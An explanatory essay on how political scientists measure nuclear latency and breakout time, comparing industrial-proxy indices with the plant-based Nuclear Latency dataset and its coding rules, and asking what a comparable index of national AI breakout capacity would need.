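# Measuring nuclear latency, and what a comparable index of national AI breakout capacity would need

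## What nuclear latency is and why states' capacity is measured

Nuclear latency is the capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and nine have them today, because South Africa dismantled its own. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted 31 states that had the capacity at some time between 1939 and 2012, including the ten that went on to build weapons. Later counts are slightly higher, with 32 states in Whitlark and Mehta's *Hedging Our Bets* (2019) and 33 in Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024), a talk on his book of that name.

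Specialists do not fully agree on what nuclear latency means. At a 2014 Washington workshop summarized in the Wilson Center's *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, some participants wanted a precise, agreed definition and others preferred a general one. Ford (2024), a former US official responsible for nonproliferation, writes in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* that he thinks latency is real but finds the concept "somewhat slippery". Most recent quantitative work avoids the problem by counting a state as latent if it runs a plant that enriches uranium or one that reprocesses spent reactor fuel, because such plants can produce the material a bomb needs.

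### The steps to a weapon

A state that wants a nuclear weapon has to obtain fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium), turn it into an explosive device (weaponization), and fit the device to a delivery system such as a missile. Obtaining the material is by far the hardest of these tasks, according to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann, 2024); a state that has enough of it can make a crude Hiroshima-type bomb with relative ease. A state could in theory steal or buy the material, but nuclear powers have generally made their own.

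A state can make fissile material for a bomb by enriching uranium or by producing plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent U-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. The rest is almost all U-238, which behaves the same way chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by their tiny difference in mass. In recent decades, plants have usually done this by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant extracts it from the spent fuel. Researchers call both kinds of facility ENR (enrichment and reprocessing) plants.

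Of eighteen states that pursued centrifuge enrichment, only seven succeeded, according to figures that Fuhrmann takes from a 2005 study and updates for Iran. The successful states took ten years on average to reach a first demonstration plant and fifteen to reach a large one. Iran took twenty-one. A state with working centrifuges may therefore be a decade or two ahead of a state that starts from nothing.

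That head start is not guaranteed. The United States had made little progress on enrichment or reprocessing when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and it had a deliverable weapon less than four years later. Fuhrmann thinks a highly industrialized state might now do the same in under a year if it made the bomb its top priority. No state has tried this recently, so the figure is a guess, but it is still a reason to be careful with averages across programmes of very different urgency.

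ENR plants also have an ordinary civilian use, so their presence alone proves little about a government's aims. Conventional power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and some planned small reactors will need between 5 and 20 per cent, according to *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent U-235, but most of the work of reaching that level comes at the start. Natural uranium contains roughly 140 kilograms of U-238 for each kilogram of U-235. Enrichment to 4 per cent reduces that to 24 kilograms, and enrichment to 90 per cent reduces it to about a tenth of a kilogram. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already removed more than four-fifths of the U-238, which is a rough guide to how much of the effort is already done.

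Reprocessing raises the same problem. Japan has extracted plutonium from spent power-reactor fuel at its Rokkasho plant, and Fuhrmann quotes a warning from the International Panel on Fissile Materials that countries with such plutonium could make weapons from it within weeks. Whitlark and Mehta stress that acquiring latency is legal under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and gives its members a right to peaceful nuclear technology. By contrast, a power reactor without an ENR plant can run on fuel that someone else supplies, and its plutonium stays in the spent rods.

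### Capacity and intention

Latency describes what a state can do, and states with very different plans can have it. The Netherlands enriches uranium on a large scale for reactor fuel. Whitlark and Mehta list it with Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic and Spain as the only latent states that never had a weapons programme. Few outsiders, if any, think the Dutch want a bomb, but the Dutch could build one fairly quickly. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, ranks the Netherlands with Germany and Japan among the states best placed to gain political advantage from this ability.

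Iraq before 1991 had ENR facilities too, and it had an active weapons programme. Fuhrmann (2025) argues in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that a state has a dedicated programme when its leaders have decided to develop the bomb and do not intend to turn back, and the work is a high national priority with broad domestic support. Iraq spent the decade after 1981 trying hard to build a weapon. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein began a crash effort to build one by April 1991. The war ended in February 1991, and intrusive inspections followed.

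Hedging falls between these cases. It means keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons without having a programme to build them. Levite described it in *Never Say Never Again* as a national strategy between pursuing the bomb and giving up the pursuit. Japan is the standard example. It has a large civilian fuel cycle, and a former defence minister, Satoshi Morimoto, has said that its latency has "very great defensive deterrent functions".

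It is harder to establish whether Japan is hedging than whether it has the plants. Fuhrmann and Tkach suggest that it may have developed ENR technology partly to keep open the option of building weapons, while Whitlark and Mehta describe its present aims as purely civilian. Spain's intentions are also hard to judge. It is on their list of states that never had a weapons programme, yet Fuhrmann recounts that in 1973 the Spanish government showed Henry Kissinger a study indicating that it could build a weapon quickly. Official explanations do not help much either, since Whitlark and Mehta's statistical work links the acquisition of latency to rivalries, alliances and economic capacity, and generally not to energy needs. Researchers comparing many states therefore tend to record plants first and treat intention as a separate, less certain variable.

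### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time between deciding to break a limit and having what it prohibits, which in nuclear policy is usually enough fissile material for one weapon. RSIS describes the calculation for uranium, which uses a country's declared stock of enriched uranium and the capacity of its enrichment plants to estimate how long the country would need to produce 25 kilograms of U-235 at 90 per cent purity. The stock matters as much as the enrichment capacity, because uranium at 60 per cent needs much less further work than uranium at 4 per cent.

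Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set limits on enrichment to keep the country's breakout time at one year, so that other governments would have time to resolve a crisis by diplomacy. But a breakout time of this kind does not cover weaponization or delivery, and it can miss whatever a state has hidden because it is calculated from declared material and known plants.

Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon vary widely. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could have a crude device within a year. Fuhrmann notes that other analysts prefer two years, and some say less than six months. Joe Biden, as vice president, told Xi Jinping that Japan could do it "virtually overnight". Some of this spread is real disagreement about Japanese engineering, and some is probably diplomacy. Part of it may also come from leaving the endpoint vague,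 since a single crude device, a warhead on a missile and a small arsenal would take different lengths of time.

### What a dataset is for

A negotiator dealing with one country needs only a careful estimate for that country on one date. A latency dataset applies one rule to every state in every year, usually in a table with one row per state-year (one state in one calendar year). For example, Belgium ran a pilot-scale reprocessing plant from 1966 to 1974, so under a rule that requires a working plant of at least that size, Belgium counts as latent in the nine rows for those years and in none of the later ones.

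Researchers can use such a table to compare states that no single expert knows well, follow the spread of the technology over decades, and check general claims against more than a few famous cases. Most discussion of nuclear latency focuses on Iran, Iraq and North Korea, which caused more alarm than most latent states. A claim based on those three could easily be wrong about Canada or Brazil.

Measuring latency also matters for agreements. According to Fuhrmann, Thomas Schelling suggested in the 1970s that the useful question about a country is how long it would need to get a bomb if it decided to. Classifying countries only as nuclear or non-nuclear hides these differences. Two states may both comply fully with a ban while one is weeks from a weapon and the other is ten years away. Their partners would want to watch the first more closely, and would have far less time to react if it left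 the agreement.

### Does latency deter or provoke?

The claim that researchers have most wanted to test concerns war, and there are two opposite expectations about it.

One is that latency deters. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and added that the decision depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The country then had reactors and a small reprocessing facility near Belgrade. Fuhrmann, who recounts the episode, describes several ways such a threat could work. The attacker might end up with a nuclear-armed enemy, which would leave it worse off even if the enemy never used the weapons. In a long war, the defender might finish a bomb and use it. Or the attacker might not be sure that the defender is still unarmed. In the early 1990s, for example, the CIA put the chance that North Korea already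 had one or two weapons at about even.

The other expectation is that latency provokes rivals. A rival that sees an enrichment plant may conclude that a bomb will follow and attack while it still can. Israel bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered preventive attacks on an adversary's nuclear plants. A state that expects its opponent to grow stronger also has a reason to settle other disputes, such as one over a border, by force now. If two rivals are both latent, each may hurry to build nuclear weapons before the other does. Kenneth Waltz, who argued that actual nuclear weapons keep the peace, thought that latent ones would bring this kind of instability.

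A nuclear-armed state can retaliate at once, but a latent one has to survive long enough to build the weapon. States can fall quickly, as Poland did in 1939, when Germany and the Soviet Union overran it in little more than a month. If a defender is five years from a bomb and the attacker expects to win in four, the threat of nuclear retaliation is empty. The threat may still matter in a smaller conflict, where the attacker does not intend to destroy the defender's government and will have to live next to it afterwards. This is one reason to expect that the time a state needs to build a weapon matters, and that classifying states only as latent or non-latent loses useful information.

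If latency deters, other states should start fewer disputes with latent states than with otherwise similar states that lack ENR plants; if it provokes, they should start more. Published tests have produced different results. Fuhrmann and Tkach found fewer disputes, while Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, found no deterrent effect. Latency could also deter disputes with some states and provoke them with others. Fuhrmann now argues something close to this, that latency tends to help states that look restrained and endanger those that seem to be racing for a bomb. The average effect across all states could then be near zero even though latency mattered a great deal in each case.

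### The same question for AI

States that agreed not to develop AI systems above some level of capability would face a similar problem. A state whose companies already build systems just below that level could break the agreement much sooner than one that would first have to acquire the hardware and find the engineers.

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting a very large collection of numbers until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The work runs on AI chips, specialized processors that data centres link together by the thousand. With twice as many chips, a developer can in principle finish the same job in about half the time. The resulting numbers are the model weights. Anyone who has a copy of them and enough chips to run the model can use it without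 repeating the training.

A stock of chips is somewhat like enrichment capacity because it limits how fast a state could produce what is prohibited. Model weights fit the comparison less well because, unlike plutonium, they can be copied without reducing what the owner has. A state might therefore break a limit by copying another state's model instead of training its own.

AI breakout capacity is how quickly a state could obtain an AI system of a stated capability after deciding to break or leave an agreement that limits such systems. No standard measure of it exists, so a negotiator has no table of states and years with which to compare two signatories.

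## Choosing what to count: industrial proxies or fuel-cycle plants

Published counts of latent states range from 5 to 69. They differ partly because they refer to different dates, but mostly because analysts chose to count different things.

Frank Barnaby used the loosest definition, implying in 2004 that any state with a civil nuclear programme has latency. Fuhrmann and Tkach, who compared the earlier counts before making their own, thought this could include as many as 69 countries. Stephen Meyer's narrower test, in his 1984 book *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, was whether a country had the industry and specialists that a bomb programme needs. Richard Stoll extended Meyer's data to 1992, and Jacques Hymans used Stoll's figures in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), quoted an estimate in a 2004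 speech.

Nelson and Sprecher (2010) have the smallest count. Their paper, *Are sensitive technologies enablers of civil nuclear power?*, examines why some states rely on nuclear electricity more than others. According to Fuhrmann and Tkach, the study included only states without nuclear weapons that could make nuclear fuel in large plants.

| What a state needed in order to count | States | Date | Analyst |
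| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A civil nuclear programme | up to 69 | published 2004 | Barnaby |
| The industry for a bomb programme, assuming anyone can get uranium | 48 | 1992 | Stoll (also used by Hymans) |
| The know-how to make a weapon | 40 or more | 2004 | ElBaradei |
| The industry for a bomb programme, plus its own uranium deposits | 34 | 1982 | Meyer |
| Any enrichment or reprocessing plant | 31 | any time from 1939 to 2012 | Fuhrmann and Tkach |
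| A large plant making nuclear fuel, and no nuclear weapons | 5 | published 2010 | Nelson and Sprecher |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Fuhrmann and Tkach's 31 is a total for more than seventy years, while Meyer's 34 is for 1982 alone. Only 22 countries were running plants in 1987, the peak year, so Meyer's figure is probably about 50 percent higher than the number of states with working plants in 1982.

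ElBaradei's figure needs the most care because it came with a condition that others have left out. He said that, by some estimates, 40 or more countries had the know-how to make nuclear weapons, and that if they also had the fissile material, everyone else would be relying on their good intentions. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, traces how the condition was lost. An Austrian government statement in 2007 changed "know-how" to "technical capability", and Greenpeace had already claimed that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons within several months. Fuhrmann and Tkach cite Sagan's chapter, yet they still list ElBaradei as having said that 40 countries were capable of making nuclear weapons.

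### Meyer's ten indicators

Meyer worked out what a basic, low-technology weapons programme would need and looked for signs of each item in national statistics. Sagan lists ten items: mining activity, uranium deposits, metallurgists, steel, a construction workforce, chemical engineers, nitric acid, electricity, nuclear engineers and other scientists, and specialists in electronics and explosives.

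Meyer could not count the specialists directly, so he used proxy indicators, which are easily observed signs of a capacity. He treated a country as having nuclear engineers if it had operated a research reactor (a small reactor for training and experiments) for three years. He treated it as having electronics and explosives specialists if it had a car industry, or if it both assembled cars and manufactured radios and televisions.

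Several of the ten tests overlapped. Crude steel output was the test for both steel and metallurgists, and steel plus cement was the test for construction workers. A country with a steelworks and a cement works had passed three of the ten.

Meyer required a country to have known uranium deposits, but Stoll's update assumed that every country had been able to obtain uranium since 1970. The number of states counted as capable rose from 34 in 1982 to 48 in 1992. Sagan calls the new uranium assumption a hidden change in the coding and attributes much of the apparent spread to it. That seems right, although some of the fourteen extra states may have qualified through industrial growth.

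### The Jo and Gartzke index

Jo and Gartzke (2007) wanted to explain why states start nuclear weapons programmes and why some go on to possess weapons. They needed a measure of ability that covered nearly every country, but Stoll's data covered only 68. Their index covers 192 countries up to 2002, for a total of 8,278 state-years.

*Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) describes how the index is built. A state gets one point for each of seven components, for a total score from 0 to 7.

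| Component | What earns the point | Main source of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear material | Known uranium deposits, or uranium already produced | OECD reports and country studies |
| Metallurgists | Production of crude steel or aluminium | UN Statistical Yearbook |
| Chemical engineers | Production of nitric or sulphuric acid | UN Statistical Yearbook |
| Nitric acid for explosives | Production of non-organic fertilizer | UN Statistical Yearbook |
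| Electronics and explosives specialists | Making or assembling vehicles, and making radios or televisions | UN Statistical Yearbook |
| Nuclear engineers | Three years of operating a reactor | IAEA |
| Electricity | At least 200 megawatts of capacity, or output equivalent to 50,000 tonnes of oil | UN Statistical Yearbook |

Apart from electricity and the three reactor years, no component has a minimum quantity. A country that assembles a few thousand cars a year and makes radios gets the same point as Japan. Jo and Gartzke chose yes-or-no scoring because they saw no clear way to decide how much steel or acid was enough, and they report that other ways of building the index did not substantially change their results.

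The data come in two versions. In one, a state gets a point only while it produces the item. In the other, it keeps the point permanently, on the assumption that it retains the technology. Scores in the permanent version can never fall, so they will tend to show latency spreading even if many countries are closing factories.

Sagan says that Jo and Gartzke dropped mining, steel and the construction workforce from Meyer's list, but their codebook says they dropped mining, cement, and coal coking or petroleum distilling, which had served as a sign that a country could make nuclear graphite. Cement and the construction workforce are the same item under two names, so the two accounts differ only on whether Meyer's tenth indicator was steel or graphite. The difference hardly affects the scores. The codebook gives a correlation of 0.987 between the seven-part index and Meyer's ten-part one, which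 suggests that the three dropped indicators had added almost no information.

The correlation with Stoll's data is also high, at 0.910. But indices that rank countries in nearly the same order can still produce very different counts, because a count depends on the threshold the analyst chooses.

### Full marks without fissile material

In 2001 Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all scored 7, the highest possible value, although none could make fissile material. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that all four had research reactors but no nuclear power plants, and lacked the trained people to build bomb-related facilities themselves.

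Five of the 7 possible points require only an ordinary industrial economy with some steel or aluminium, acid, fertilizer, vehicle assembly with radios or televisions, and a modest electricity supply. The sixth comes from the research reactor.

The seventh point is for uranium. On Sagan's reading, a state with no deposits could earn it by acquiring uranium for a research or power reactor. A single research reactor, bought abroad with its fuel, might then earn both of the nuclear points. The index does not measure whether the state can enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

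Industrial proxies can also understate a country's capability. According to Sagan, North Korea lacked three of the seven components in 2001: chemical engineers, nitric acid, and electronics and explosives specialists. That leaves it with 4 points, although it had already separated plutonium from the fuel of its Yongbyon reactor and tested a weapon five years later. Trinidad and Tobago had no uranium and no reactor, but it had the other five components and so scored one point more than North Korea.

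South Africa scored 5, below Egypt, which had two research reactors. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, and in 2002 it still held between 450 and 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under IAEA inspection. Its two lost points were for chemical engineers and nitric acid. This is hard to believe for a country with such a large mining industry, and the cause may be gaps in what South Africa reported to the UN. Missing reports could also explain some of North Korea's zeros.

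Better data would correct some of these scores, but adding the points together is also a problem. Stoll described his ten criteria as necessary conditions for making nuclear weapons. If fissile material is necessary, a state without a way to get it should fail however many cars it makes. Adding the points instead lets a television factory make up for a missing reactor. A researcher could give the nuclear components more weight, which would put North Korea above Trinidad. But no set of weights can separate two states that both have full marks, even if only one of them has a reprocessing plant.

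### Sagan's argument for counting plants

Sagan thinks political scientists had confused self-sufficiency with latency. Self-sufficiency is how independent a long-term weapons programme could be, and latency is how quickly a state could build a weapon from where it is now. Meyer's list is mostly about self-sufficiency. A state with its own uranium, steel and engineers could perhaps eventually build everything at home.

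He doubts that self-sufficiency has mattered much in practice. Citing Itty Abraham, he notes that every nuclear-armed state has had some outside help. Even the United States and the Soviet Union drew on foreign scientists, and the Soviet Union also relied on spies.

How fast a state could build a nuclear weapon depends mainly on fissile material, so Sagan would begin an assessment with the facilities that produce it. He would ask whether the state has them, how large its reactors are, what fuel they use, and how long it would take to build whatever is missing.

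The choice of measure had already affected a policy debate. Hymans saw a "yawning gap" in Stoll's data between the number of states that could build weapons and the number that had, and he argued that controls on the supply of nuclear technology were becoming less useful. Jo and Gartzke concluded that the spread of technology was outweighing the restraining effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sagan replied that much of this spread came from the way they measured it. For example, Jo and Gartzke measured the diffusion of nuclear knowledge as the logarithm of the number of years since 1938, which is the same for every country in a given year and rises even if no country learns anything new.

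In *Swords from Plowshares* (1977), Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues had already sorted states without nuclear weapons by their access to fissile material. They estimated that nine states with full access, including Japan, West Germany and Canada, could each have a bomb in one year. Another fifteen had a reactor but no material outside its fuel rods, and would need four years because they would first have to build a reprocessing plant. All other states would need at least six. Sagan criticizes these estimates for relying on American experience, and finds the six-year figure especially optimistic. Still, the grouping avoids the main fault of the industrial indices, since it would have put Thailand and Colombia in the four-year group at best in 2001.

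Fuhrmann and Tkach later cited Sagan's advice to look at plants as a reason for their approach, and Whitlark and Mehta also count plants. But Sagan called any general measure of latency probably "a chimera", because states that start from the same technical position can take very different lengths of time to build a weapon. An internal Japanese study, for instance, reportedly put Japan three to five years from a weapon, much longer than the usual outside estimates. It assumed a new breeder reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and a prototype warhead small enough for a missile.

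A count of plants also depends on how large a plant must be to qualify. The count is 31 states if plants of any size qualify and 5 if only large ones do. The stricter rule has a serious weakness because it leaves out South Africa, which, like Israel and North Korea, produced material for weapons without a plant of commercial size. But a small plant may not bring a state very close to a bomb. Sagan describes a 2006 study in which Robert Harney and colleagues broke a uranium weapon project into 196 tasks and estimated that a state with a prototype enrichment plant would still need 216 weeks to make its first weapon. Sagan thinks this estimate is probably too long for a government willing to skip American standards of testing and reliability.

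### What proxies do better

The most obvious advantage of the industrial indices is coverage. The UN has published figures on steel, acid and electricity for most countries over many decades, and other researchers can check them in a library. To collect plant data, a researcher has to search trade journals and government reports one country at a time.

A steel industry is also difficult to hide. A government can decline to send its figures to the UN, but outsiders can usually still see its power stations and car factories. By contrast, 21 of the 31 states in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data built at least one enrichment or reprocessing plant in secret, so a plant count for the current year may miss the states that matter most.

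Industrial proxies also reflect a country's ability to build fuel-cycle plants it does not yet have. At the time of Pearl Harbor, a plant count would have scored the United States at zero, while an index of industry and scientific training would have ranked it near the top.

Industrial proxies also have a statistical advantage for Jo and Gartzke's project, which was to predict when a state begins a weapons programme. They dated the start of undeclared programmes by a noticeable increase in nuclear activity, which by their definition includes building enrichment and reprocessing plants. Iran's second programme begins in 1984 in their data, partly because Iran had reopened an isotope separation facility the year before. If they had also used plants to measure ability, they would have been predicting the programme partly from itself. They avoided this by using the industrial index, and found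 that states with higher scores were more likely to start programmes. Thailand's full score is less of a problem for this purpose, since the score was meant to show that Thailand had an industrial base to start from.

A country with such a base may still be far from having a plant. Sagan cites figures from a 2005 report by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on nineteen countries that took an interest in reprocessing. Thirteen succeeded in producing material, and they took an average of ten years to produce significant quantities. Sagan warns against treating this average as a forecast, because it mixes advanced industrial states with poorer ones and export controls have since tightened.

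A proxy measures a state's potential to acquire the means of making a weapon, while a plant count measures whether it already has them. Someone asking which states might start a programme in the next twenty years can reasonably use proxies, but a government that wants to know how much warning it would have if a treaty partner withdrew needs a plant count. The same distinction applies to AI, where the number of computer science graduates would be a proxy and a register of AI chips would be closer to a plant count. An index can include both measures but should report them in separate columns, because adding them together could give Thailand the same total for its industry as North Korea gets for its plants.

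## Coding the plants: the rules of the Nuclear Latency dataset

Each row of the Nuclear Latency dataset describes one ENR plant, so a researcher who wants state-years has to work them out from the plants' dates. When Fuhrmann and Tkach introduced the dataset in 2015, they explained how they searched for and classified plants, in enough detail for a reader to follow the process for a single country and see where the coder has to make a judgement.

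### Which countries to search

The coder first checks whether the country ever built a research reactor, as sixty-nine countries did. Fuhrmann and Tkach treat the reactor as a sign that a country had the technical, financial and political capacity to go further. They admit this is a low bar, since even Jamaica operates one, but they think a state without a research reactor is extremely unlikely to have built an ENR plant.

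The dataset's rules would exclude a plant built by such a state, as Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge. The gap is probably harmless for reprocessing, because a reprocessing plant is useless without spent fuel from a reactor. It is a little more worrying for enrichment, because centrifuges need only uranium gas and electricity, and a state could in principle build or buy them without running a reactor of any kind.

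In this dataset, coders use reactors only to decide where to look for enrichment and reprocessing plants. They search Thailand and Colombia, which had the maximum score on Jo and Gartzke's index, but give them no credit for having reactors.

For each of the 69 countries, Fuhrmann and Tkach filled in a coding sheet with the facts about its plants and the source of each fact. Their open sources included trade journals such as *Nuclear Fuel* and *Nucleonics Week*.

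They also used the IAEA's database of fuel-cycle facilities, which is official but incomplete. According to the IAEA's *About Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, it lists civilian facilities of every kind, from uranium mines to stores for spent fuel, and records each one's scale (laboratory, pilot or industrial) and status, such as under construction, in operation, on standby or decommissioned. The agency revamped the database in March 2023. It offers a user guide for "facility and country coordinators", which suggests that national officials supply at least some of the entries. A government with a secret plant has no reason to enter it. A coder who relied on this database alone would miss many plants with military uses, which make up more than half of the Nuclear Latency dataset.

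Fuhrmann and Tkach included a plant only if they had at least two independent sources for its existence, and for most plants they found five or more. They ruled a country out only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such a plant. Thirty-eight of the 69 countries met that test and the other 31 had at least one plant, so no country was left undecided.

That result is surprisingly clean, since sources probably do not often say that a country never tried reprocessing. A coder may have to decide whether a survey of a country's nuclear programme that mentions no reprocessing plant is evidence that it had none. Five writers can also agree because none of them has heard of a secret site. A third category, for countries where the evidence is thin, would have been more cautious. Fuhrmann and Tkach accept that they may have missed some secret plants, and expect most of these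 to be recent and in states suspected of wanting a bomb.

### What counts as one plant

A plant enters the dataset once construction starts, even if it never runs, though most were completed. Two technologies at one site count as two plants. Oak Ridge, in the United States, has one row for a plant that separated uranium isotopes by diffusion and another for a plant that used electromagnets. The Siberian Chemical Combine in Russia also has two rows, because it switched from diffusion to centrifuges in the early 1970s. A plant that moves also counts as a new plant. Iran has separate rows for the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran and for Natanz, because it moved its enrichment work from one to the other in the early 2000s.

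Separating technologies makes sense because a state that has learned to run centrifuges has gained a capability that its old diffusion plant did not give it, and a list of sites would hide that change. But the rules make the number of plants a poor guide to capacity. Iran's move to Natanz added a plant to its total, even though relocating equipment does not by itself produce more uranium. The total also stays the same if a state fills an existing hall with ten times as many centrifuges.

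China, France, India, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each built ten or more plants. Iran is the only one of the seven that has never built a nuclear weapon, and it may be in this group partly because of how the rules treat moves and small facilities. Six states built only one plant each. Fuhrmann and Tkach warn that the number of plants does not always match a state's ability to produce fissile material, since a few large enough plants could supply a modest arsenal.

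### Argentina, row by row

Version 1.2 of the dataset is available in a form prepared for R, a programming language for statistics. Its documentation page, *nl_1.2_df*, shows the first few of the dataset's 253 rows, including four for Argentina.

| | Ezeiza | Ezeiza II | Pilcaniyeu, first plant | Pilcaniyeu, second plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | reprocessing | reprocessing | gaseous diffusion | gaseous diffusion |
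| Size | laboratory | pilot | pilot | pilot |
| Construction | 1968 | 1978–1990 | 1979–1987 | from 2000 |
| Operation | 1968–1973 | no date | 1987–1994 | no date |
| Begun in secret | no | no | yes | no |
| IAEA safeguards | no | no | no | yes |
| Military | no, but ambiguous | no | yes | no |
| Foreign assistance | no, but ambiguous | no, but ambiguous | no, but ambiguous | no, but ambiguous |

Under a rule that requires a working plant, Argentina counts as latent from 1968 to 1973 and again from 1987 to 1994. It does not count as latent in the thirteen years between, although for most of that time it was building a pilot reprocessing plant openly and an enrichment plant in secret. In 1986, a year before the enrichment plant opened, Argentina is coded zero, the same as Jamaica.

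A researcher could count from the start of construction instead. Argentina would then be latent continuously from 1978 to 1994, but partly because of Ezeiza II, which has no operating date. Neither rule suits every purpose, but the dataset allows both because it dates construction and operation separately.

Coding Pilcaniyeu as two rows was another judgement. Both rows have the same technology and place name, so the rules about moves and technologies do not explain the split. The file also has columns for a second period of operation, so a coder could have recorded the later work as the revival of an old plant. The choice changes the number of plants but not whether Argentina was latent in a given year.

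*data-raw/nl_1.2.R*, the script that prepared the R version, shows that the original file uses the codes 7777 and 9999 in place of some years. The codes presumably have different meanings, but the script turns both into blanks. Algeria's only plant opened in 1992 and has a blank for its closing date, probably because it was still open in 2012. Ezeiza II has a blank in the same column because it never opened. From the R version alone, a reader cannot always tell whether an event had not happened or its date is unknown.

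### Size and technology

The coder puts each plant into one of three size classes borrowed from the IAEA. Laboratory plants usually exist to show that a technology works, pilot plants usually come before large-scale production, and commercial plants run on an industrial scale. About 40 per cent of the plants are laboratory plants, and the rest are split evenly between pilot and commercial.

These classes describe the usual path of a civilian programme, but they hide large differences in output, since one commercial plant can enrich many times more uranium than another. They also do not separate safe plants from dangerous ones. In the late 1970s Italy sold Iraq a laboratory-scale reprocessing facility, and officials in the United States and elsewhere argued that even this would let Saddam Hussein make nuclear weapons.

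Three rough size classes are much easier to code than annual capacity. Enrichment capacity has a standard measure, the separative work unit, and reprocessing capacity can be given in tonnes of spent fuel. Civilian operators often publish these figures, but military operators generally do not, so a coder would have to estimate many of them or leave them blank. The R script has a code for unknown military use but none for unknown size, so Fuhrmann and Tkach apparently managed to assign every plant to a size class. Without capacity figures, however, users cannot calculate from the file how soon a plant could produce material for one weapon.

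Coding a plant's technology rarely requires much interpretation. The technology column lets researchers ask narrower questions, for example about centrifuges alone. The article and version 1.2 of the dataset each list seven enrichment methods, but the lists differ. The article includes a pyrometallurgical method, which the dataset omits, and the dataset splits diffusion into gaseous and thermal.

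### Military use and secrecy

A plant counts as military if a source states that it was part of a weapons programme, if it produced fissile material for bombs or its builders meant it to, or if the armed forces took part in building or running it.

The last condition is broader than the others, since a navy that enriched uranium only for submarine reactors would meet it. Under these rules, about 60 per cent of the plants had military uses, and 22 of the 31 states had at least one such plant. Russia and the United States together built nearly 40 per cent of the military plants. Fuhrmann and Tkach describe the 22 states as having wanted, at least in part, the capacity to make bombs, but military involvement alone is not enough to support that claim.

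The Nuclear Latency dataset does not count hedging as military, so it codes Japan's plants as civilian. That seems sensible, because coders would otherwise have to guess at private motives.

A bigger difficulty is that a plant's purpose can change. Fuhrmann and Tkach note that some plants moved between military and civilian work, and that some French ones did both at once. The public file records military use in a single yes-or-no column, without dates, so a plant that made bomb material for ten years and reactor fuel for the next thirty has the same entry throughout. A second column marks cases where the evidence was ambiguous, so users can rerun an analysis without them.

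Coders mark a plant as secret if open records suggest that work on it began without the outside world's knowledge. According to Fuhrmann and Tkach, all 21 states with such plants arguably had dedicated weapons programmes, though how much some of them wanted the bomb is still debated. Algeria is an awkward case because version 1.2 lists its one plant, a set of hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material) at Ain Oussera, as secret but not military, with the ambiguity flag set.

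The secrecy column does not give the year outsiders learned of the plant. This omission matters for any claim about deterrence, because a rival cannot react to a plant it does not know about.

### Inspections, outside help and shared ownership

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting checks that verify whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach coded the IAEA column from the agency's own list of safeguarded facilities. Inspectors do not necessarily visit every plant on the list. For example, because its budget is limited, the IAEA does not usually inspect American ENR plants on site. Closed plants can also remain under safeguards.

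Another column covers two regional systems, Euratom in Europe and a joint agency of Brazil and Argentina. Each applies to all its members' non-military facilities, so the coder can often fill in the column from a plant's location and purpose.

By the end of 2012, about half of all ENR facilities were under international safeguards. The proportion was low from 1970 to 1990 and rose after the Cold War, partly because several unsafeguarded plants closed, so the increase overstates how many more plants inspectors could visit. As with military use, the public file has no column for the year safeguards began.

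The R version has another problem, which Fuhrmann and Tkach did not cause. Its script converts both "yes" and "no" in the regional column to "false", so no plant appears to be under Euratom or the Brazilian–Argentine agency. Anyone studying safeguards should use the original spreadsheet.

Foreign assistance means that another state approved the transfer of key components or technology for designing, building or running the plant. Unauthorized company sales and uranium supplies do not count. Fuhrmann and Tkach give the example of centrifuge equipment that reached Iran through the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Those shipments qualify only if the coder treats the network as an arm of the Pakistani state rather than a private business.

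Judgements of this kind seem to be common. Of the first seven rows in version 1.2, which cover Algeria, Argentina and Australia, five have a flag for ambiguous evidence on foreign assistance. Seven rows are a tiny sample, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the foreign assistance column without checking the flags.

States had some foreign help with 70 of the 241 plants in the original data, and 27 of the 31 states had help with at least one. Earlier datasets on nuclear assistance, including one by Fuhrmann, recorded only what states obtained from abroad, so they would have left out the roughly 170 plants that states built on their own.

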